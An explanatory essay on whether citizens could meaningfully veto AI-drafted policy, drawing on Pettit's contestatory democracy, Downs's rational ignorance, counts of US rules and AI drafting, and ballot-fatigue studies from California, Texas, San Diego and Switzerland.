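# Ballot fatigue, roll-off and citizen attention when many policies are open to veto

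## What is a citizen veto over AI-drafted policy, and how could too many decisions spoil it?

A citizen veto over AI-drafted policy is an arrangement of government in which an artificial intelligence system writes policy proposals and citizens hold the power to stop them. The system that does the writing is the AI drafter. Its proposals take effect unless citizens reject them, and rejection is all that citizens can do, because the veto gives them no power to write a proposal or to amend one. AI drafting has already begun: the first law written entirely by AI passed in Brazil in 2023, according to Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*

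A citizen veto is attractive because an AI does the slow, expert work of drafting policy while people keep the final say. But people need time to read the proposals. An attention budget is the time that a citizen, or all citizens together, will spend reviewing policy in a year. If an AI drafts far more proposals than that budget can cover, people may keep voting and objecting while their decisions have little to do with what the proposals contain.

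*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* uses the term *AI epistocracy* for rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, alone or together. Such an AI can rule without anyone's agreement, whereas an AI that drafts policy under a citizen veto needs the agreement of citizens, at least formally. If citizens stop using the veto with judgement, the two systems differ only on paper.

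### Citizens as editors

In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), the political philosopher Philip Pettit sets out a theory of how people can control laws they did not write. He argues that democratic control has two dimensions, electoral and contestatory. In the electoral dimension, the people act as the laws' author by choosing among representatives who compete to offer policies. In the contestatory dimension, they act as editors, much as a newspaper's editors deal with what contributors send in. People who believe that a decision does not serve the common interest can challenge it, argue that reasons the whole community recognises do not support it, and have some prospect of getting it changed or thrown out.

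Elections are meant to prevent what Pettit calls false negatives, which are failures to notice a policy that the community's shared reasons would support. Contestation is meant to prevent false positives, which are policies that those reasons do not support but that are adopted anyway because a majority or a group of insiders has pushed its own interest through.

When an AI drafts policy, a veto lets citizens block a bad proposal (a false positive) but not obtain a good one that the AI never drafted (a false negative). Citizens would still need elections or some other channel to tell the drafter what they want. Some writers think writing the rules matters more than blocking them, so even a well-used veto would give citizens the lesser role. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that law's claim to legitimacy rests on its authorship by the political community, and recommends that representative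 panels of citizens, with balanced briefings and moderated discussion, help write the rules that AI systems follow.

Pettit describes three kinds of control that a newspaper editor has. She has *interventional* control when she rejects a piece or has it rewritten. She has *inhibitory* control when contributors guess what she would refuse and leave it out. She has *virtual* control over everything she prints, even the pieces she never touched, because she could have stopped them and so shares responsibility for them. Only interventional control requires her to act. She has the other two because the newspaper would have been different if her views had been different.

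A veto that citizens hardly ever use may still be strong, because the drafter may be sending them proposals they like. But it is strong only if citizens would reject a proposal they disliked, and for that they have to read the proposals. *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (Pettit, 2025) describes "standby" contestation, in which citizens are poised to protest at abuses they perceive. Citizens who have stopped reading won't perceive abuses in the proposals, so they are not on standby in any useful sense.

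A citizen veto also departs from Pettit's model in ways he might not welcome. In his model, citizens acting as editors may ask for amendments, and their complaints go to courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, who weigh the reasons offered rather than the number of people complaining. A citizen veto would instead do this editing by mass vote. Pettit places the referendum on the authoring side of democracy, as a way to assert a collective will, and he assumes that government by plebiscite is infeasible and would be bad for deliberation.

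Pettit anticipated the problem of volume. Newspapers, he observes, issue guidelines and ask contributors to consult them early, rather than relying on catching faults one submission at a time. The political equivalents are constitutional limits, consultation before a decision, and independent officials such as auditors, all of which reduce the number of decisions anyone needs to contest. His 2025 text adds bodies that protest on the public's behalf, including non-governmental organisations, inspectorates and citizen assemblies.

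### Two forms of the veto

Two forms of citizen veto matter here, and both resemble older institutions in the republican tradition that *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) draws on. James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English writer, wanted a small senate to propose measures and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them. In republican Rome, the consuls had to persuade the tribunes, officers of the common people, not to use their veto. Harrington's assembly would have to decide on every measure, while a tribune had to act only when he objected.

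In a **ballot veto**, officials put every proposal to a vote, and a proposal fails if a majority votes No. In a **triggered veto**, a proposal takes effect unless enough people object in time, so not responding has the same effect as approving.

Suppose an AI-drafted policy would reroute a bus line in a town of 10,000 adults. Of the 300 residents who study the proposal, 180 dislike it and 120 like it. The other 9,700 do nothing. Under a ballot veto, the proposal loses 180 to 120 and the bus keeps its old route. Under a triggered veto that requires 500 objections within sixty days, the 180 opponents are too few to block the proposal, and the route changes.

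Opinions and effort are the same in both cases, but the 9,700 affect the result differently. Under the ballot veto they count for neither side, and those who vote decide. Under the triggered veto each of them in effect approves the new route, even those who dislike it or have never heard of it. The triggered veto also allows the reverse, where 500 determined objectors block something nearly everyone else wants.

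### Roll-off, choice fatigue and voter fatigue

Three terms from the study of voting describe how people may respond to too many decisions. They are easy to confuse because each describes a response that can reduce the number of votes on a question.

*Roll-off*, which some studies call selective abstention, means casting a ballot but leaving some of its questions blank. It can be measured by counting the blanks, but it has no single cause. A resident who skips the bus question may be tired, or she may drive to work and not care about buses.

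*Choice fatigue* is a change in how people decide, caused by the decisions they have just made on the same ballot. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) apply the term to elections in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*. It is one possible cause of roll-off, but it can also affect the answers of people who complete the ballot. For example, the resident might read the first ten questions carefully and then mark No on the remaining thirty just to finish.

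*Voter fatigue* occurs across ballots and means lower turnout caused by being called to vote often. A resident who stays at home for the fourth vote of the year leaves no questions blank, because she has no ballot. Only a ballot veto can produce these effects in their strict sense, because a triggered veto has no ballot paper or polling day. Under a triggered veto, the only sign of public fatigue is that people don't file objections they would otherwise have filed.

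### Measuring a veto with two numbers

Critics of such schemes fear that the veto could become a *rubber stamp*, used so rarely that bad proposals pass almost as often as good ones. They also fear a *random veto*, which citizens use about as often against good proposals as against bad ones.

Here, a bad proposal is one that citizens would reject if they were fully informed and each judged by her own preferences. The vote a person would cast under those conditions is her *correct vote*. This definition doesn't depend on what experts or the AI drafter think. If informed residents would gladly pay for a bus line that loses money, the bus line is a good proposal even if an economist disagrees.

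Two numbers describe any veto: the chance that citizens veto a bad proposal and the chance that they veto a good one. If both are near zero, the veto is a rubber stamp. If they are about equal and above zero, it is random. If the veto works, the first is much higher than the second. Suppose an AI drafter writes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

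| | Chance of vetoing a bad proposal | Chance of vetoing a good proposal | Bad proposals that take effect | Good proposals lost | Bad share of what takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 2% | 1% | 98 | 9 | 9.9% |
| Random veto | 30% | 30% | 70 | 270 | 10% |
| Working veto | 80% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |

Under the random veto, a tenth of the policies that take effect are bad, the same share as in the drafter's proposals, even though 300 rejections make the veto look vigorous. The rubber stamp leaves the set of proposals nearly unchanged and rejects fewer good ones than the random veto does.

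A simple tally of vetoes would not show any of this. If citizens reject 3 percent of the proposals they see, they may be catching every bad proposal in a batch that contains few, or they may be picking at random. The two numbers distinguish these cases. They also account for Pettit's inhibitory control, because a drafter that has learned to avoid bad proposals will face few vetoes, but the chance of stopping a bad one if it wrote one can still be high. However, the two numbers can't be calculated directly from the election returns, which don't record how people would have voted had they been informed.

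It also matters whether inattentive voters leave a question blank or guess. Suppose the 300 residents who study a proposal split 180 to 120 against a bad one and 180 to 120 in favour of a good one. If the other 9,700 leave the question blank, the bad proposal is always vetoed and the good one never is. If all 9,700 toss a coin instead, their votes will typically favour one side by about 100 (the square root of 9,700), which is more than the 60-vote margin among those who studied the proposal. The chance of vetoing a bad proposal then falls from 100 percent to about 73 percent, and the chance of vetoing a good one rises from zero to about 27 percent.

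Random votes tend to cancel out, but shared habits do not. If each of the 9,700 non-readers has a 51 percent chance of marking No, their slight lean adds an average of 194 votes to the No margin, which outweighs the readers' votes. The town then vetoes about 99 percent of bad proposals and 91 percent of good ones, which is close to a random veto at a very high rate. A slight lean towards Yes would give something close to a rubber stamp.

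### Why one voter has little reason to study a proposal

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard reason to doubt that more than 300 people would read the proposal. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) argues that people gather information as long as the expected return exceeds what they give up to get it, which is mainly time, even when the information is free. The expected return on political information is the gain from voting correctly instead of incorrectly, multiplied by the probability that the vote decides the outcome. In a large electorate that probability is tiny, so the expected return is usually too small to justify even a trivial amount of time. Downs concluded that most citizens act rationally when they stay uninformed, which is called *rational ignorance*.

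A voter gains by studying a proposal only if *p* × *B* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that her vote decides the matter, *B* is what the right outcome is worth to her and *c* is the value of the time she spends studying. Suppose a bad proposal would cost each resident $200, her vote has one chance in a thousand of being decisive, and the text takes half an hour to read. Her expected gain from that half hour is 20 cents. But if all 10,000 residents of the town read the proposal, they spend 5,000 hours to protect $2 million, or $400 for each hour of reading. Everyone would be better off if everyone read, but each resident does better still by leaving the reading to others. The same problem arises under a triggered veto, where an objection matters only if it is the one that brings the count up to the threshold.

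Societies usually solve this kind of problem by compulsion, as when they tax people to pay for defence. Downs thought compulsion would fail here because a government cannot easily measure how well informed someone is, there is no agreed rule for how much each citizen ought to know, and the intrusion would probably harm people more than a better-informed electorate would benefit them.

Downs was writing about elections, in which a voter chooses between parties once every few years. Under a citizen veto, she faces the same calculation for every proposal. Each one takes more time to read, and none makes her vote more likely to be decisive. Some information does reach people without effort, and Downs mentions small talk, the newspaper at the barber's and the car radio. News of a rerouted bus might travel that way, but it is hard to imagine news of several hundred proposals doing so. Downs also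 saw that voters save effort by comparing the parties' ideologies instead of their policies. An ideology used like this is a *cue*, a signal that a voter uses in place of studying a proposal. An endorsement by a party or group can also be a cue.

In Cato Unbound's *ignorance yes rational no* (2013), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objects that the long odds against one vote being decisive can explain people's ignorance only if people know those odds. By Downs's logic, a voter who believes that her vote may well settle the matter has no reason to stay ignorant, so if she is ignorant anyway, something else must explain it. This is a fair criticism of rational ignorance as psychology, but the expected return on half an hour's reading is still 20 cents, whether or not the voter has worked it out. Friedman's point does matter for the choice of remedy, because raising the return on reading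 will not help much if people fail to read for some other reason, such as thinking they already know enough.

Downs allowed for exceptions, since some people enjoy being informed, some expect a close result, and some want to sway other voters or lobby the government. Lobbying takes expert knowledge, which few people can acquire in more than one or two areas, so they mostly specialise in whatever provides their income. Downs inferred that democratic governments tend to favour producers over consumers, although consumers are more numerous. A veto that depends on volunteers to do the reading could have the same bias. In the town with the bus line, the drivers and the shopkeepers along the old route will read the proposal closely, but most of the passengers will not.

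## How much policy is there to review, and how much could AI add?

Swiss voters have decided close to ten national proposals a year since 1991, according to Le News, compared with about one a year in the second half of the nineteenth century. Cantons and municipalities also hold their own votes. But these ballots cover only a small part of Swiss law. Changes to the constitution go to a vote automatically, while an ordinary law goes to a vote only if opponents collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days, which doesn't happen for most laws.

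The United States holds no national referendums, but most of its states put questions to their voters. In October 2026, Jacobson reported in *Elections, Taxes, Transgender Policy, and More* that 39 states had at least one measure on the November ballot. The national total of measures was broadly in line with recent years. Californians could vote on a wealth tax for billionaires and Coloradans on a state income tax, but neither group had to study the other's measure.

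Government agencies make rules in far larger numbers. US federal agencies issued 2,441 final rules in 2025, the lowest number since counting began in the 1970s, according to *Chapter 3* of a yearly survey by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation. They issued 3,248 in 2024 and an average of 4,596 a year in the 1990s. By late August 2026 they had issued 1,932, a pace of about 3,000 for the year, according to the institute's *The week in regulations* (2026). Other countries also make many detailed rules, such as Britain's statutory instruments.

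Most of these rules are small. One week's batch in August 2026 included squid quotas, tuna quotas, administrative requirements for walnuts and a new wine-growing area called Columbia Hills. Only 155 of the 2025 rules met the government's definition of "significant". A citizen veto over everything US agencies issue would still cover about 3,000 proposals a year, some 300 times as many as the Swiss decide nationally, not counting any that AI might add.

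### What AI has done to drafting so far

The US Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, pipelines and freight trains, has the most ambitious known plan to write rules with AI. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the department meant to use Gemini, Google's AI model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. Complex rules can now take months or years. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone," which suggests that quantity mattered more to him than quality.

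The results so far are modest compared with those aims. ProPublica knew of only one rule that the department had drafted with AI, a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished. At a staff demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text.

The number of rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, hasn't surged either. Agencies published 287 final rules in July 2026, down from 326 a year earlier, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026). In the column's October edition, Leahey (2026) counted 234, down from 275 in October 2024. A government shutdown makes October 2025 a poor comparison. These totals cover every agency, under an administration that wants less regulation, so they can't isolate the effect of Gemini in one department, but they suggest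 that faster drafting has not yet meant more rules.

In August 2026, Politico reported that US congressional staff and outside groups were drafting bills with Claude and ChatGPT. It also reported that the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into the text of bills, was spending more time repairing such drafts than it would need to write them itself. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, notes that this comparison came from one unnamed person who had advised the office. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials, but nobody has published a measurement of the extra time.

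The mistakes can be hard to spot because a bill that makes the wrong policy choice can still read well. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) repeats an example from Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, about whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.

According to Stan's account of the office's March 2026 testimony, its lawyers prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the Congress of 2023 and 2024. Members introduced about a third of the bills. The office now has 78 attorneys, 59 percent more than in the Congress of 2019 and 2020, but their average experience has fallen by 22 percent, and 58 percent of them have served less than a decade. The office told Congress that it was bracing for AI-drafted work.

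Ballou (2024) told the House that the office's output rose from 24,524 drafts in 2017 to 33,321 in 2023, and most of the increase came before ChatGPT existed. AI therefore did not start this growth, but it seems to have changed how much repair each draft needs.

Hiring more lawyers helps only slowly, because the experts in each area of law must also train the newcomers. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) describes another response, a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. This frees lawyers to work for clients who do want one, but some bills now move ahead without the legal review that the office exists to provide.

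The European Parliament has had similar trouble. *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Parliament's staff increasingly meet amendments written by AI, some of which cite laws that do not exist. In one case an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and the Parliament's legal experts needed two days to show it was wrong. The administration is preparing guidelines that call for thorough checking and for openness about AI use. Staff have had to disclose their AI use since 2024, but members do not have to do so for speeches or amendments.

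Nobody knows how much policy AI has drafted, partly because politicians seldom say when they use it. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported that researchers found AI-written text in up to 15 percent of parliamentary speeches in Britain and Sweden, with no disclosure. No US regulation limits the use of AI to write laws, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*.

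In all these institutions, text has become easy to produce but is still hard to check. The Transportation Department has also lost people who do the checking, including more than 100 attorneys since January 2025. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes that agencies should not use AI output where verifying it takes as much effort as doing the work from scratch. For example, a lawyer can quickly check an AI's conclusion that a rule complies with one court case, but checking that it complies with every relevant case means doing the research again.

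Better models will make fewer legal mistakes, which may ease the strain on legislative lawyers. But better drafting alone does not save time for citizens with a veto. They have to decide whether they want the policy, and a flawless draft takes them as long to read as a poor one.

### The attention budget

Suppose a citizen spends 24 hours a year reviewing policy, a little under half an hour a week, and needs 30 minutes to judge a proposal. She can judge 48 proposals a year. If the government sends her 3,000, she has 29 seconds for each, enough to read the title and perhaps a sentence of summary.

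Even if she spent 100 hours a year reviewing proposals, she would have only two minutes for each. Spending half an hour on each of the 3,000 would take 1,500 hours, which is most of a full-time working year.

Suppose the country has ten million citizens like her. Together they have 240 million hours, or 80,000 hours for each of the 3,000 proposals. That is enough for each proposal to get half an hour from 160,000 people. The country therefore has enough time even though each citizen does not, and its problem is how to divide the reading, perhaps among panels of citizens, so that somebody looks properly at each proposal.

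The last column of the table assumes that only 3 percent of citizens take part, the same share that studied the bus proposal in the imaginary town.

| Proposals a year | Time per proposal for one citizen | Total hours per proposal, all 10 million taking part | Total hours per proposal, 3% taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Swiss national votes) | 2 hours 24 minutes | 24 million | 720,000 |
| 155 (significant US rules, 2025) | 9 minutes | 1.5 million | 46,000 |
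| 3,000 (all US final rules, 2026 pace) | 29 seconds | 80,000 | 2,400 |
| 30,000 (ten times as many) | 3 seconds | 8,000 | 240 |

Half an hour is probably a low estimate of the time a proposal needs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's page counts imply that the average final rule filled just under 7 pages of the Federal Register in 2025 and about 14 in 2024. If a page of its small type holds 1,000 words and people read 240 words a minute, reading the average rule once takes 28 minutes at the 2025 length and 58 minutes at the 2024 length. Neither figure includes time to think about the rule or hear the other side. A vehicle fuel-efficiency rule from Trump's first term ran to 1,105 pages, which would take about 77 hours to read, more than three years of this citizen's budget.

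Suppose instead that a sound judgement on a proposal takes 500 people ten hours each, or 5,000 hours. If all ten million citizens take part, they can review 48,000 proposals a year. If 3 percent do, they can review 1,440, less than half the number US agencies issue now. So the collective surplus exists only if participation is fairly high or reviewing each proposal takes fairly few hours.

The surplus of reading time also depends on population, so towns would run short of readers long before countries did. A smaller population has less time to read but not necessarily fewer proposals, and an AI could write 3,000 for a town about as easily as for a nation. A town of 10,000 adults with the same habits has 240,000 hours of reading time, or 80 hours per proposal. If only 300 residents take part, that falls to 2.4 hours per proposal, enough for fewer than five half-hour readings.

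Choosing what to read also takes time. A citizen who spends ten seconds on each of 3,000 titles uses more than eight of her 24 hours, which leaves time to study 31 proposals, about 1 percent of the total. Officials could sort the proposals for her, as US agencies do when they label a rule significant, but then officials would decide what most citizens see. Officials can also redefine the label. The Biden administration raised the cost threshold for the most expensive class of rules from $100 million a year to $200 million, and the Trump administration changed it back.

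Even if citizens divided the reading evenly, with each studying 48 of the 3,000 proposals, only 1.6 percent of the electorate would know what any one proposal contained. Under a ballot veto, the other 98.4 percent could still vote on it. If the 160,000 readers split 60 to 40 against a bad proposal, their margin would be 32,000 votes, which, unlike in the small town, is enough to outweigh random voting by everyone else. But if just 50.2 percent of the non-readers voted Yes, their margin would be about 39,000 votes, and the bad proposal would probably pass. Dividing the reading therefore works under a ballot veto only if non-readers abstain or have some way to follow those who read.

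### More proposals, or only better ones?

People still do most of the drafting at the agencies that issue the 3,000 rules a year. Whether an AI drafter would raise that number depends largely on what its operators ask for. An official who wants to overwhelm the public with proposals will ask for as many as possible, while one who wants few vetoes might ask for a short list, with each proposal tested against alternatives and revised many times before anyone sees it.

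AI could add to the number of policies to review by making rules faster to write. An agency won't write a separate rule for every bus stop or stretch of river if each one takes months of staff time, but it might if a draft takes 20 minutes. It could also revise its rules every year instead of every decade. Repeals add to the count too, because citizens may want to keep a rule that the government wants to drop. According to ProPublica, the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group within the Trump administration, proposed in 2025 to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Citizens with a veto over that programme would have to review the repeals one by one or in a few enormous packages.

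Worse, an operator who expects citizens to dislike a measure could also have the drafter split it into dull pieces, or issue it in the same week as 500 harmless ones. This would be especially tempting under a triggered veto, since a proposal that nobody notices takes effect.

However, drafting was never the only obstacle to making policy. House lawyers already prepare almost three bills for every one that a member introduces, so many finished drafts are never introduced. US agencies have also been moving towards fewer, longer rules. They issued about 30 percent fewer final rules in 2024 than in an average year of the 1990s, but the number of pages devoted to final rules reached a record.

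Combining policies into longer rules reduces the number of proposals more than it reduces the effort of reviewing them. The US defence bill for 2025 had 1,008 pages when it left committee, drew more than 1,387 proposed amendments and had 1,484 pages when it passed the House, according to Burke. Under a citizen veto, the bill would be one proposal, but it would take as long to read as the same text split into a hundred. Citizens could not amend it, so anyone who objected to one clause would have to accept that clause or reject the whole bill.

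Procedural rules also affect the number of bills. House members filed more than 10,000 bills in 1977, partly because limits on co-sponsorship led them to file duplicates, and the House did not exceed that number again until the 2023–2024 Congress. A cap on the number of AI-drafted proposals would probably lead to larger bundles unless it also limited the length of each proposal.

Even if better drafting lowers the share of bad proposals, their number can rise if volume grows enough. Suppose a drafter writes 3,000 proposals a year, 10 percent of them bad, and a later model cuts the bad share to 2 percent. At the same volume, the number of bad proposals falls from 300 to 60, but if the operators use the new model to write 30,000 proposals, the number rises to 600. The bad proposals are also harder to find, because a citizen who studies 48 proposals chosen at random would find about five bad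 ones from the old drafter and about one from the new.

Ascher argues that agencies should use no more AI text than humans can oversee. The same rule could apply to a citizen veto, with the number of proposals each year limited by the hours citizens actually spend on review. If 3 percent of citizens took part and did the fuller kind of review, the limit would be 1,440 proposals a year, however many the AI could write.

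## Do voters skip questions, or vote No more, on a long ballot?

A limit of 1,440 proposals a year would still put 360 on each ballot if citizens voted four times a year, as the Swiss do. That is far more than voters have faced in the past. *Ballot order effects in direct democracy elections* (Matsusaka, 2016) mentions a 1914 California ballot with 48 propositions, but the ballots it analyses, from California since 1958 and Texas since 1986, had at most 29. Evidence from these shorter ballots can show how voters start to respond as the number of questions grows, but not how far that response would go with 360.

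Under a ballot veto, tired voters who skip a question leave the decision to others, while those who mark No just to finish vote against the proposal whether it is good or bad.

### The same proposition at different places on the ballot

Officials seldom arrange a ballot at random, which makes fatigue hard to measure. Among 678 California propositions from 1958 to 2014, Matsusaka found that approval fell by about half a percentage point with each place down the ballot. But for most of that time California listed the legislature's proposals ahead of those that citizens put forward by petition. Voters approved 72 percent of the legislature's proposals and only 37 percent of the citizens'. Once he allowed for the type of proposal, the decline was about half as large.

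Augenblick and Nicholson got round this problem with precinct results from San Diego County for 1992 to 2002. Ballots there listed federal, state and local candidates before the state propositions. The number of candidate races depended on where a voter lived. If one precinct had a state senate race and its neighbour did not, voters in the first precinct reached every proposition one decision later. Because both precincts voted on the same propositions on the same day, the researchers could compare how people answered the same question after more or fewer decisions.

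Augenblick and Nicholson found that voters who had already made more decisions left more questions blank and relied more on shortcuts, such as voting for the status quo or for the first candidate listed. According to Matsusaka's account of their results, a proposition's Yes vote fell by 0.12 percentage points for each place further down the ballot. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8 percent, and 6 percent of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

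The 8 percent is a share of the blanks, not of all voters. If 100 people skip a question, about eight do so because of fatigue, and the other 92 would have skipped it anyway. The effect on Yes votes is also small, but it can decide a close contest. At 0.12 percentage points per place, moving a proposition twenty places down the ballot lowers its Yes vote by 2.4 points, which would turn a 52 percent majority into a defeat.

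It is less obvious why tired voters would mark No. In a race between candidates, a voter who stops at the first acceptable name favours whoever is at the top of the list, but a proposition offers only Yes and No. Fox and Hounds Daily's *Long Ballot Blues* (2016) quotes Augenblick and Nicholson's explanation that people who are tired of choosing prefer the status quo, "which for state and local propositions means voting no." Matsusaka describes two ways this might work. People tend to look first for reasons to support an option, and they may think of fewer when they are tired. Or they may see a new law as a risk and the existing law as the safe choice.

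Both explanations suggest that fatigue would increase vetoes of AI-drafted policy, but the second depends on how voters see the default. If officials tell them that a proposal will take effect unless they reject it, they may start to see letting it through as the safe choice. The American evidence can't show whether this would happen, because in those elections a proposition became law only if voters approved it.

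### Texas draws lots

Since 1986, Texas has used a lottery to order its ballot propositions, all of which are constitutional amendments proposed by the legislature. A popular proposition is therefore as likely to come last as first. Matsusaka examined the 240 propositions that appeared up to 2015 and found a correlation of -0.01 between position and approval, which is practically no relation. When he compared propositions only with others on the same ballot, approval rose slightly toward the bottom of the ballot, but by too little to distinguish from chance. He also estimated, as Augenblick and Nicholson had, what would have happened if every proposition had been listed first. Even using the estimate that put low positions at a disadvantage, only one of the 240 would have passed instead of failing.

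California holds no such lottery for propositions, so he compared election results there with the Field Poll, a long-running survey of the state's voters that measured support for propositions before voters saw them on the ballot. The poll covered only about a third of the propositions and often asked about them in a different order, so its results should not reflect ballot position. If a low position reduces support, propositions near the bottom should lose more support between the poll and the election than those near the top. The 242 propositions he compared lost six points on average, but each place down the ballot added only 0.07 points to the loss, again too little to distinguish from chance.

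The Texas amendments are often technical, and most came up in odd-numbered years with no major candidates on the ballot. The Field Poll chose prominent or controversial measures, which usually shared the ballot with big races. Neither of these very different sets shows a clear position effect, so it is less likely that Matsusaka just picked an unusual state. He also describes two survey experiments, one in Florida and one by the Field Poll, that found no consistent advantage in coming first.

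He did find that approval was lower on ballots with more propositions. Each additional proposition was associated with approval 0.4 points lower in Texas and 0.3 points lower in California for every proposition on the ballot, including the first.

| Change to the ballot | Where | Average change in the Yes share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All propositions move one place down, behind another candidate race | San Diego County | -0.12 |
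| One proposition moves one place down among the others | Texas, same-ballot comparison | +0.20 (could be chance) |
| One proposition moves one place down among the others | California | -0.07 (could be chance) |
| The ballot gains one more proposition | Texas | -0.40 |
| The ballot gains one more proposition | California | -0.30 |

The evidence on ballot length is weaker than the evidence on position because nobody assigns the number of propositions at random. Long ballots might include more weak proposals, which would have struggled on a ballot of any length. This objection applies less to the California figure than to the Texas one, because the California figure starts from each proposition's support in the poll. For weak proposals to explain the California result, they would have to lose more support than strong ones during the campaign, which is possible but assumes more than that they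 were weak to begin with.

### Why both studies could be right

In Augenblick and Nicholson's data, the whole block of propositions moves up or down behind the candidate races, while in Matsusaka's, one proposition moves within the block. Both results could hold if voters do not work through the propositions in order. Matsusaka suggests that people may arrive with a list of the few propositions they care about, vote on those first and then mark No on the rest. A proposition's place in the block would then make no difference, but a longer ballot would have more propositions outside people's lists, and earlier decisions about candidates might leave voters with less energy for all the propositions.

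He also offers an explanation unrelated to fatigue. Voters may resent being asked so many questions and vote No on all of them. Election returns can't show whether a No vote came from fatigue or resentment. The result for a citizen veto would be much the same, except that a rest between questions would help only the tired voters.

The numbers are also closer than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Matsusaka's California estimate is imprecise and allows a loss of up to 0.31 points per place, which easily includes the San Diego figure of 0.12. His Texas estimate rules out losses of more than about 0.1 points, so the San Diego figure is only just outside it. The studies disagree more sharply about how many outcomes would change, which is 6 percent of propositions in the San Diego study and almost none in Matsusaka's. Matsusaka thinks San Diego may have had closer contests, in which small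 effects matter more. He also points out that the 6 percent comes from imagining each proposition at the top of the ballot, above all the candidates, where no proposition in the data appeared. An extra candidate race could also change how people vote on propositions in ways other than moving them down the ballot, such as by attracting attention to the election.

None of this contradicts the finding that people skip more questions further down the ballot, because Matsusaka counted only Yes and No votes. So the evidence for extra blanks is stronger than the evidence for extra Noes. If long ballots do produce more Noes, the number of propositions probably matters more than their order.

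A general lean towards No would probably make a citizen veto worse. Suppose each proposal added to a ballot lowers support for every proposal by 0.3 points, so that adding 30 lowers it by 9 points. A good proposal that would have won with 55 percent then gets 46 percent and fails. The lean helps only when it defeats bad proposals that would otherwise have passed narrowly, so its value depends on whether voters were too willing to approve proposals to begin with. Matsusaka similarly says of his own results that nobody can tell whether the loss of support on long ballots is good or bad without knowing whether approval rates are too high or too low.

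The effect must level off as ballots get longer, because at 0.3 points per proposal, 360 proposals would reduce support for each one by 108 points, which is impossible. The elections in these data don't show where it levels off. Some US states limit ballot length by capping the number of propositions. According to Matsusaka, Arkansas and Illinois allow at most three constitutional amendments from the legislature on one ballot, and Mississippi allows at most five citizen initiatives.

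### Which questions voters skip

In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) use this example in *The Swing Voter's Curse* because fatigue cannot explain the gap. Illinois prints constitutional proposals at the top of the ballot, so almost a million people skipped the first question and went on to vote for governor.

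Since March 2020, Los Angeles County has deliberately used a similar order, with local contests first and national ones last. In the official order, the presidential race moved from first place to 39th and the race for mayor from 35th to first. According to a report by Los Angeles County (2024), voting rose by 11.6 percent for mayor and 16.8 percent for city council, while voting for president fell by 2.5 percent. Some people telephoned the county to ask where the presidential contest was. Eric McGhee and Mindy Romero, researchers hired by the county, concluded that voters look for the contests they care about and find them wherever they are.

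They also found that each place down the ballot reduced the votes cast in a contest by about 0.2%, under both the old order and the new one. Position therefore matters, but less than interest. Other changes complicate the before-and-after comparison. The county introduced new voting machines and replaced its neighbourhood polling places with vote centres at the same time, and the pandemic then moved many voters to postal ballots.

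Interest also affects how carefully people choose when they do answer. California draws a random alphabet before each local election to order the candidates' names. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, used these draws to study 23,000 local races over three decades. Candidates listed first gained 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage was close to zero in races for mayor but reached 4 points for obscure posts such as public finance officer, and it shrank as Google searches for an office rose. These were contests between candidates, but they suggest that some people might skip the dullest proposals on a long ballot and others might answer them with little thought.

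The reasoning that Downs applied to elections can be extended to a ballot with several questions. Some of the costs of voting, such as the trip to the polling station, arise once per voting day. The cost of working out an answer arises again with each question. Once a voter has a ballot in front of her, she answers question *j* only if

*p* × *B*ⱼ − *I*ⱼ ≥ 0

where *p* is again the chance that her vote decides the result, this time as she sees it, *B*ⱼ is the benefit, and *I*ⱼ is the cost of informing herself about that question. The left-hand side is the question's net benefit. If it is negative she leaves the question blank, even if the question comes first and she is wide awake.

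Swiss surveys make it possible to test this. After each federal vote between 1988 and 2016, interviewers asked people how they had voted, how important each proposition was to them on a scale from 0 to 10, and whether they had found it hard to decide. The importance rating stands in for the benefit, and difficulty deciding stands in for the effort of getting informed. Difficulty deciding offset about 0.9 points of importance. Nobody measured *p* directly, but people tended to rate a proposition as more important when the result was close.

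People who voted on days with several propositions left 4.1 percent of their answers blank. A one-standard-deviation rise in net benefit, which reflects interest and ease of decision, cut abstention by 3.3 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation move down the ballot raised it by 1.1 points. Interest and ease of decision therefore mattered about three times as much as position. Both effects also appeared in the official count of blank votes.

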